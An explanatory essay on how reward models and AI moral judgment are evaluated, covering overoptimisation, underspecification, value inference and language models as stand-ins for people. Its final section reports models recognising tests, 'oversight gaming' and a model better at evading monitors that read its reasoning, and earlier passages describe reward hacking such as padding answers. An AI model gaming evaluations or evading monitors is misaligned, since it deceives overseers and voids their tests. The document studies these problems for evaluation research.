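Most developers care less about a reward model's accuracy than about whether it helps them produce a better AI system. They can use it in two main ways. In *best-of-N* selection, the system writes several answers and the developer keeps the one the reward model scores highest. In *reinforcement learning*, training repeatedly changes the system to make high-scoring answers more likely.

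Scores on RewardBench 2 predict the results of best-of-N selection well. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each choose from 16 answers to each question in seven other tests. The models' RewardBench 2 scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the answers they chose.

The results were different for reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train the same language model, which began with an average score of 54.1 on nine tasks. Very weak reward models gave worse results, but those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 raised its average to about 60. Some of the most accurate reward models did much worse because they had started from a different language model than the one being trained. They conclude that accuracy is necessary for good results but not sufficient.

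Other studies have found even weaker relationships. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that among the best models of the time, higher scores on the original RewardBench went with worse results after training. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) trained four language models with 13 reward models each. The correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the improvement it produced was below 0.4, and sometimes negative, even for versions of accuracy they had designed to predict improvement better. Scores on *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a benchmark built around individual users' tastes, had a rank correlation of 0.37 with the results of reinforcement learning, compared with 0.14 or less for two alternatives.

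### How optimisation finds a reward model's mistakes

A held-out score estimates a reward model's accuracy on new cases from the same source, but training a system against the reward model changes the mix of answers it scores. An answer can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, and training makes both kinds of answer more common.

Suppose the quality of a system's answers follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a reward model's score is that quality plus an independent error with the same distribution. The reward model then orders 75% of random pairs correctly, like the proprietary one in *DualEval*. If the system writes 16 answers and keeps the one with the highest score, that score averages 2.5, of which 1.25 is quality and 1.25 is error.

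Choosing from more answers still helps in this example, since the best-scoring of 1,000 answers has an average quality of 2.3. Suppose that one answer in 1,000 earns a score of 10 through some trick, such as inventing impressive references, although the answer's quality is −3. Only 0.2% of random test pairs include such an answer, so the reward model's measured accuracy barely changes. A set of 16 answers includes one 1.6% of the time, and the average quality of the chosen answer is still about 1.2. A set of 1,000 includes one 63% of the time, and the average quality falls to about −1.1, worse than picking an answer at random.

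This decline is called *overoptimisation*. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured it in 2022, using a large "gold" reward model in place of human labellers. They trained smaller reward models on its verdicts, optimised language models against the smaller ones, and scored the results with the gold model. Both scores rose at first, but with enough optimisation the gold score fell while the smaller model's score kept rising.

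They measured the amount of optimisation by the *KL divergence*, which says how far the probabilities of the system's outputs have moved from where they started. For best-of-N selection, it is approximately ln *N* − (*N* − 1)/*N*, or 1.8 for 16 answers and 5.9 for 1,000. If *d* is the square root of the divergence, the improvement in the gold score closely followed

*d*(α − β*d*)

where α and β depend on the reward model. The improvement peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and disappears at twice that distance, so four times the best amount of divergence undoes all the progress. Larger reward models gave higher gold scores. The size of the system being trained made little difference, although, as *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) notes, Gao and colleagues tested only two sizes.

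They had no equally clear law for the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one. If *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* the permitted divergence, the best achievable improvement grows roughly as

√(min(ln *M*, *K*))

The logarithm appears because *M* comparisons can involve at most 2*M* answers, and the expected quality of the best of many random answers rises very slowly as the number of answers grows. Going from 10,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(ln *M*) by only 17%. Allowing more divergence than about ln *M* brings no benefit and risks overoptimisation. The proof assumes that the quality of one answer gives no information about the quality of another, but a pretrained network can generalise between answers. Even so, the formula closely fitted the results of experiments with a 70-billion-parameter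 gold model.

A more accurate reward model can be easier to exploit. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained judges to compare short stories. Judges that reasoned before answering matched the gold model's held-out verdicts more often than judges that answered immediately. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, the immediate judges produced better writing models. One writer trained by a reasoning judge reached a rating of 803 and then fell to 501, while its counterpart trained by an immediate judge peaked at 961. Earlier, less accurate versions of a reasoning judge sometimes produced better writers than the finished version.

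The gold model in that experiment was itself a judge that answered immediately, so it may have shared some preferences with the judges that did best. It agreed with the votes of Reddit users on 79% of held-out pairs of human stories, but nobody checked whether people also preferred the stories by the winning writers. A limited follow-up with a different judge was inconclusive.

### What makes a reward model useful

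Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart they are. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove that even a perfectly accurate reward model can train a system extremely slowly if it gives nearly equal scores to the answers the system is likely to produce. The minimum training time they derive is inversely proportional to the cube root of the variance of those scores, so it is ten times longer when the variance is a thousand times smaller. A reward model may give clearly different scores to one system's typical answers and nearly equal scores to another's, so no single benchmark score can show how useful it will be for both.

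Shang and colleagues prove, in a simplified setting, that a reward model's wrong scores have little effect on training when they are for answers the system almost never gives. Other wrong scores can help. Suppose the best answer to a question has a true value of 1 but is rare, a mediocre answer worth 0.8 is common, and every other answer is worth −1. Training on the true values first makes the mediocre answer more common and can get stuck there for a long time. A reward model that wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1 leads the system directly to the best one, but standard accuracy still counts that score as an ordinary error.

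The reasons behind a judge's verdicts may matter too. Lai and colleagues compared two judges whose accuracies differed by less than one percentage point on each of three tests. A language model trained with one judge kept improving, while a model trained with the other collapsed even though its reward kept rising. The judge behind the collapse more often picked the right answer for a poor reason, such as the answer's bullet points. Across the reward models they tested, accuracy correlated only weakly with the results of training (0.22 to 0.38), while the share of verdicts that were right for an acceptable reason correlated strongly (0.92 to 0.96). These correlations come from only a handful of reward models, some of which the researchers had trained to give acceptable reasons, and another language model decided which reasons were acceptable.

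Larger reward models seem harder to exploit. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes training one language model with reward models of different sizes. With a 7-billion-parameter reward model, the language model raised its scores mainly by writing longer answers. With a 72-billion-parameter one, answer length was much more stable and the language model did better on an independent test.

Developers can look for overoptimisation by regularly asking people to compare the system's latest outputs and checking whether the reward model still predicts their choices. They can then add the new comparisons to the reward model's training data. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that retraining the model this way slows overoptimisation but helps less each time.

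## Models with equal test scores that judge new cases differently

A held-out test measures a model only on the kinds of cases the test contains, so two models can get the same score and still give opposite advice about other kinds of cases.

Suppose a hospital wants a rule that predicts when its ethicist will accept a refusal of treatment. It has her verdicts on 2,000 refusals from its surgical wards and holds back 1,000 at random for testing. One team proposes accepting a refusal if the patient understands what will happen without the treatment. Another proposes accepting it if the patient still refuses when a nurse asks again the next day. In all 2,000 cases, the patients who understood refused again and the others changed their minds. Both rules match all 1,000 held-out verdicts, so the hospital can be 95% confident that each agrees with the ethicist on more than 99.7% of refusals from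 those wards.

The hospital then uses the rules on its psychiatric ward. A patient there has refused antibiotics every day for a month because he believes that his blood has turned to water and that they cannot travel through it. Under the first rule, staff should try again, and under the second, they should accept his refusal. More verdicts from the surgical wards would help the hospital choose between the rules only if they included a case like his. If one surgical refusal in 2,000 came from such a patient, a test of 1,000 randomly chosen refusals would have a 61% chance of including none.

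This is called *underspecification*. Several models do equally well on the training and test data but give different answers on other cases. It differs from overfitting, since both rules predict new surgical cases perfectly. The case of the man with the delusion distinguishes the two rules, but the hospital would look for a case like his only if it had thought of both. With a neural network, nobody has a list of the other rules that the same training could have produced.

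### Identical training with different results

In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman called the existence of many equally accurate models the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime. For *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues trained networks that differed only in arbitrary choices, such as the *random seed*, a number that sets the random steps in training. In image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records, the networks scored about the same on held-out data but behaved differently on *stress tests*, which use inputs designed to check for a particular weakness.

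Underspecification is different from a fault in the data. Surgeons sometimes draw in ink around skin lesions they think are cancerous. A network trained on photographs of those lesions has to use the ink to get the best possible score, so every well-trained copy will have the same fault. In an underspecified problem, one of the tied models may be sound, but the test gives no reason to pick it. If developers train several copies and the copies fail a stress test to very different degrees, underspecification is a likely cause.

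D'Amour and colleagues describe three kinds of stress test, all of which the hospital could use. It could calculate agreement separately for groups of patients, such as those with a psychiatric diagnosis. It could test the rules on refusals from another hospital. It could also change one fact in a case and check whether each rule's advice changes when it should.

Reward models have the same problem. In 2023 Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues trained reward models that differed only in their random seeds. The models performed similarly on ordinary test comparisons but could give very different scores to the answers that a language model produced after training. When a language model's scores rose under one reward model, they often did not rise under another trained on the same data. Averaging several reward models reduced overoptimisation, especially if they differed in their pretraining seeds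 as well as their later training, but did not eliminate it because the reward models shared some errors.

The choice of base model also affects a model's judgments. Brian Christian and colleagues reported in early 2026 that reward models built on Meta's Llama favoured language about agency, such as achievement and independence, while those built on Google's Gemma favoured language about communion, such as warmth towards others. The difference remained when the models were trained on the same comparisons with the same procedure. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) cites a finding that language models' cognitive biases depend more on the base model than on the data used to teach them to follow instructions.

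*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes a way to measure such variation that takes little compute. The researchers attached ten scoring layers, each with 2,048 trainable parameters, to one frozen language model, trained them on the same comparisons and calculated the variance of their scores for each answer. Because the ten layers rely on the same representation of the text, this method probably understates how much ten separately trained reward models would differ.

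Disagreement between copies can reveal errors before anyone collects a verdict. If two copies differ on 20% of new two-option cases, and each case has one right answer, their average error rate across all the new cases is at least 10%. Agreement is less informative because both copies can make the same mistake, just as both rules for the surgical wards can misjudge the same patient.

### Why verdicts do not reveal values

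The hospital could tell its two rules apart by asking the ethicist about the man with the delusion. But Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe an ambiguity that no number of further verdicts would remove. It concerns what a person values, rather than what she will say or do.

1. A person's behaviour results from a *reward function*, which states how much she values each outcome or action, and a *planner*, the procedure that turns those values into choices. The planner includes her biases and mistakes.
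2. An observer can see the behaviour but neither of its two sources.
3. People make systematic mistakes, so the observer cannot assume that they always choose what they value most.
4. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function.
5. Behaviour alone therefore rules out no reward function, even if the observer knows what the person would do in every possible situation.

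The fourth step is easy to prove, because a planner that ignores the reward function produces the same behaviour for every reward function. The table gives four explanations of why an ethicist would accept the religious patient's refusal of an antibiotic. Each can be extended to cover all her other verdicts.

| What she values | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| Patients' control over their own bodies, and their health | Mostly well, with some human biases |
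| Giving exactly the verdicts that she gives | Perfectly |
| Nothing | By following a fixed list of verdicts |
| The opposite of what the first row says | By reversing every judgement of the planner in the first row |

Occam's razor, which scientists often use to eliminate strange explanations, gives little reason to reject the fixed list or the reversed explanation, though most people would dismiss all of the last three as needlessly strange. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something. Any explanation of the ethicist's verdicts must contain enough information to generate them, because running the planner on the reward function produces them. No explanation can therefore be much shorter than the shortest program for the verdicts. The fixed list needs little more than that program,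 so it is among the simplest explanations. The reversed explanation needs only two more minus signs than the sensible one.

The sensible explanation is probably longer than the fixed list because it also has to specify which verdicts are mistakes and how serious they are. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of *anchoring*, in which an irrelevant number affects how much people will pay for something. A full account would have to include why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. That the sensible explanation is longer is their conjecture, which they support with evidence that judgements of irrationality vary between cultures, between people and in the same person over time. Their other results hold for any programming language in which operations like adding a minus sign are short. Someone could invent a language in which the sensible explanation has the shortest program,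 but they would need to know that explanation first.

Armstrong and Mindermann's solution is to add *normative assumptions* about what counts as roughly rational behaviour or which values are likely. People constantly infer one another's preferences and often reach the same conclusions, so they must share some assumptions of this kind. A common one in machine learning is that people choose better options more often and make random errors. For two options, this gives the Bradley–Terry formula used to train reward models. If labellers consistently choose confident answers without caring about confidence, a reward model trained this way will give confident answers higher scores, as if the labellers valued confidence.

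Asking the ethicist for her reasons would not by itself show the observer what she values, because her explanations are behaviour too, and an ethicist who reversed all her judgements could also reverse her reports of her values. Scanning her brain would not show it either unless the observer knew which activity represented values and which represented mistakes. Both kinds of evidence become useful if the observer assumes that she is usually sincere. This is a very modest assumption, and the argument is a serious obstacle only to someone who refuses to make any assumptions.

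A hospital that wants to predict its ethicist's verdicts can ignore this problem, because all four explanations lead to the same predictions. The problem arises for people who hope, as Pontier and Hoorn do, that a machine will behave better than its teachers, since such a machine has to treat some of the experts' verdicts as mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that if the machine makes no assumptions, then whatever it does, some reward function consistent with the evidence would make its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

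### Language models as stand-ins for people

Some psychologists have suggested using language models in place of human participants, at least for early work. The best-known evidence comes from a 2023 study by Danica Dillion and colleagues. They had GPT-3.5 rate the morality of 464 scenarios from earlier psychology studies, ranging from yelling at a server to seriously harming someone. Its ratings correlated at 0.95 with people's average ratings.

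Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, suspected that the models were relying on familiar wording. They changed a few words, or sometimes one letter, in each of 30 of the scenarios so that the meaning changed greatly. They randomly assigned 374 Americans to rate either the original or the reworded set from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). Four language models rated both sets ten times. One was Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 trained on about 10 million human responses from 160 psychology experiments. The researchers told both the people and the models that strange wording was not an error.

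The table shows the average ratings of four scenarios before and after the change.

| Original scenario | Change | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaigning to free wrongfully convicted prisoners | "rightfully" | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him | "shave" | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Finding a briefcase and looking for its owner | "key" | 3.36 → −0.47 | 3.64 → 3.74 |
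| Setting traps to kill stray cats | "rats" | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |

Across all 30 scenarios, the rewording moved people's average ratings by 2.20 points. It moved GPT-4o-mini's by 0.42, GPT-3.5's by 0.75, Llama's by 1.18 and Centaur's by 1.25. On the original scenarios, the models' ratings had correlations with people's of between 0.97 and 0.99. On the reworded ones, the correlations fell to 0.46 for GPT-3.5, 0.53 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.61 for Centaur and 0.64 for Llama.

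The high correlations on the original scenarios are weaker evidence than they look. Sixteen of the acts had average human ratings between 2.4 and 3.4, and the other 14 had averages between −3.5 and −2.0. A rule that gives every good act +1 and every bad act −1 has a correlation of 0.99 with these averages, as high as any language model's. A model could therefore score this well just by telling good acts from bad ones. Dillion and colleagues' full set included milder acts, so the rule would probably do somewhat worse on it.

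A similar baseline for the reworded scenarios, reusing people's ratings of the originals, gives a correlation of 0.54. Neither GPT model beat it. Llama and Centaur did slightly better, but with 30 scenarios the difference could easily be due to chance. Noise in the human ratings can't explain the models' low scores, because nearly 190 people rated each version and the margin of error for a typical average is only about 0.3 points.

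Schröder and colleagues wrote the new scenarios to expose a particular weakness, so their results do not estimate how often a model would misjudge ordinary cases. Some scenarios are bizarre, such as a man who stops his wife from leaving Earth or meeting aliens. All four models are old by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones may well detect that "rightfully" has replaced "wrongfully". The study's title claims more than its data support. Its more modest recommendation, that researchers should check a model against human answers for each new use, follows much more directly from the results.

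Defenders of the method have some good evidence. Dillion and colleagues proposed language models mainly for piloting scenarios and making preliminary predictions, and acknowledged that the models average away differences between people. Centaur's makers had tested it on experiments with altered cover stories and in a new domain, where it still predicted people's choices better than the base model did. In 2024 Luke Hewitt and colleagues asked GPT-4 to predict the results of 70 survey experiments in the United States. Its predictions correlated at 0.85 with the measured effects. The correlation was 0.90 for unpublished studies, which could not have been in its training data, so contamination does not explain all such successes. But those experiments used much more ordinary wording than "an elderly mosquito", and an average over many experiments can hide the few kinds of case where a model fails.

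### Competence and imitation

*A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (*Nature*, 2026), by researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities, calls for tests that would separate models with equal scores. It distinguishes *moral performance*, producing morally appropriate outputs, from *moral competence*, producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. Both rules for the surgical wards perform perfectly on those wards, but only the rule about understanding uses a consideration that the ethicist would recognise as a reason, which is why it also works for the man with the delusion. UAB gives organ allocation as an example of a decision for which people should want evidence of competence before relying on a model.

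The roadmap describes three obstacles. The first, the *facsimile problem*, is that a model may imitate moral reasoning from its training data without understanding it. The second is that moral decisions depend on many moral and non-moral considerations, whose importance changes with context. The third is that people in different societies reasonably hold different moral views, so a model used worldwide cannot be judged against a single set of verdicts.

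To address the facsimile problem, the researchers recommend adversarial tests, which try to make a model fail in the way an imitator would. In one example, a man donates sperm so that his infertile son can have a child. A model that matches patterns in text might condemn this because it superficially resembles incest. A competent model would discuss the considerations that apply, such as what it would mean for the child that his or her grandfather is also the biological father. Because the case is unusual, the model is unlikely to have read a standard answer to it.

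Altering the details of a case helps to detect memorised verdicts. It can also help to detect imitation if the test includes both changes that should reverse the verdict and changes that should make no difference. Replacing stray cats with rats reversed the verdict for most of Schröder and colleagues' participants, whereas changing the patient's name or the order of the options should not matter. GPT-4o-mini barely responded to relevant changes, so it would do very well on a test made up only of irrelevant ones, but a model that changed its verdict after every edit would do very well on a test made up only of changes that should reverse it.

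The roadmap also calls for confirmatory tests, which look for positive evidence that a model responds to the right considerations. A model that passed many tests of both kinds would be hard to dismiss as a simple imitator, since an imitator would need a separate trick for each kind of case. Passing would still not prove competence, because models can score equally on any finite set of tests and still judge new cases differently. Researchers also disagree about what moral competence is. MINT Lab reports that existing benchmarks use different definitions of it and so give different results about which models have it. Most also use scenarios with the relevant features already picked out, which makes imitation easier.

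Whether a model "really" understands morality is a further question, and a hospital can choose between its two rules without answering it.

### Models that recognise a test

All these tests rely on a model giving the same verdict on a case in ordinary use. That has become less safe to assume as models have become better at recognising tests. Nolan (2025), in *‘I think you’re testing me’*, reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed awareness of being tested in about 13% of transcripts from an automated assessment. According to the news site Forkast, when OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (released in September 2026) was set to reason at length, the evaluation organisation Apollo Research found signs of such awareness in 41.1% of its samples. These figures come from different tests, so they do not measure a trend.

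Evaluators usually detect this awareness by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers, so they miss cases where the model recognises a test but doesn't write that down. The newsletter Transformer reports that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning showed much more awareness of being evaluated than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's. It adds that Astra's true rate may be higher still, because Astra generally puts less of its reasoning into words. It also quotes Apollo's conclusion that low rates of misbehaviour in Apollo's tests "do not provide substantial evidence" about whether the model is aligned.

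OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) distinguishes two things a model might do when it recognises a test. A model is *metagaming* when it considers, in its written reasoning, how someone will grade or monitor it. It is *oversight gaming* when it also acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the meaning of the result. Metagaming alone need not change a verdict, just as a student can know they are being examined and still answer honestly.

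*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the system card that OpenAI published on November 17, 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same as its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on most alignment tests, but it showed more signs of evaluation awareness and in some tests was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Mowshowitz argues that similar scores could hide a decline in alignment, because he expects such tests to become more misleading over time.

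None of these tests measured agreement with ethicists, but the same problem would distort such a measurement. Suppose a model recognises 40% of a set of moral dilemmas as test questions, and agrees with the experts on all of those and on 80% of the rest. Its score is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 88%, although it would agree with them only 80% of the time in ordinary use. Agreement on the recognised dilemmas has a likelihood ratio of 1, because a model that had learned only to give the answers examiners want would match the experts just as often.

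A short dilemma with two options and a request for a verdict is easy to recognise as a test. Evaluators can make tests harder to recognise by using material from real work. OpenAI, for example, ran GPT-6 Astra on more than 54,000 simulated tasks based on its staff's use of its coding tool, and found about half as many serious flags for misaligned behaviour as with the previous model. A hospital could similarly add notes on a few test patients to those a model summarises each day, and compare the model's advice about them with its answers to the same cases in an obvious exam. If the two differ, the hospital should rely on the advice the model gave during ordinary work.
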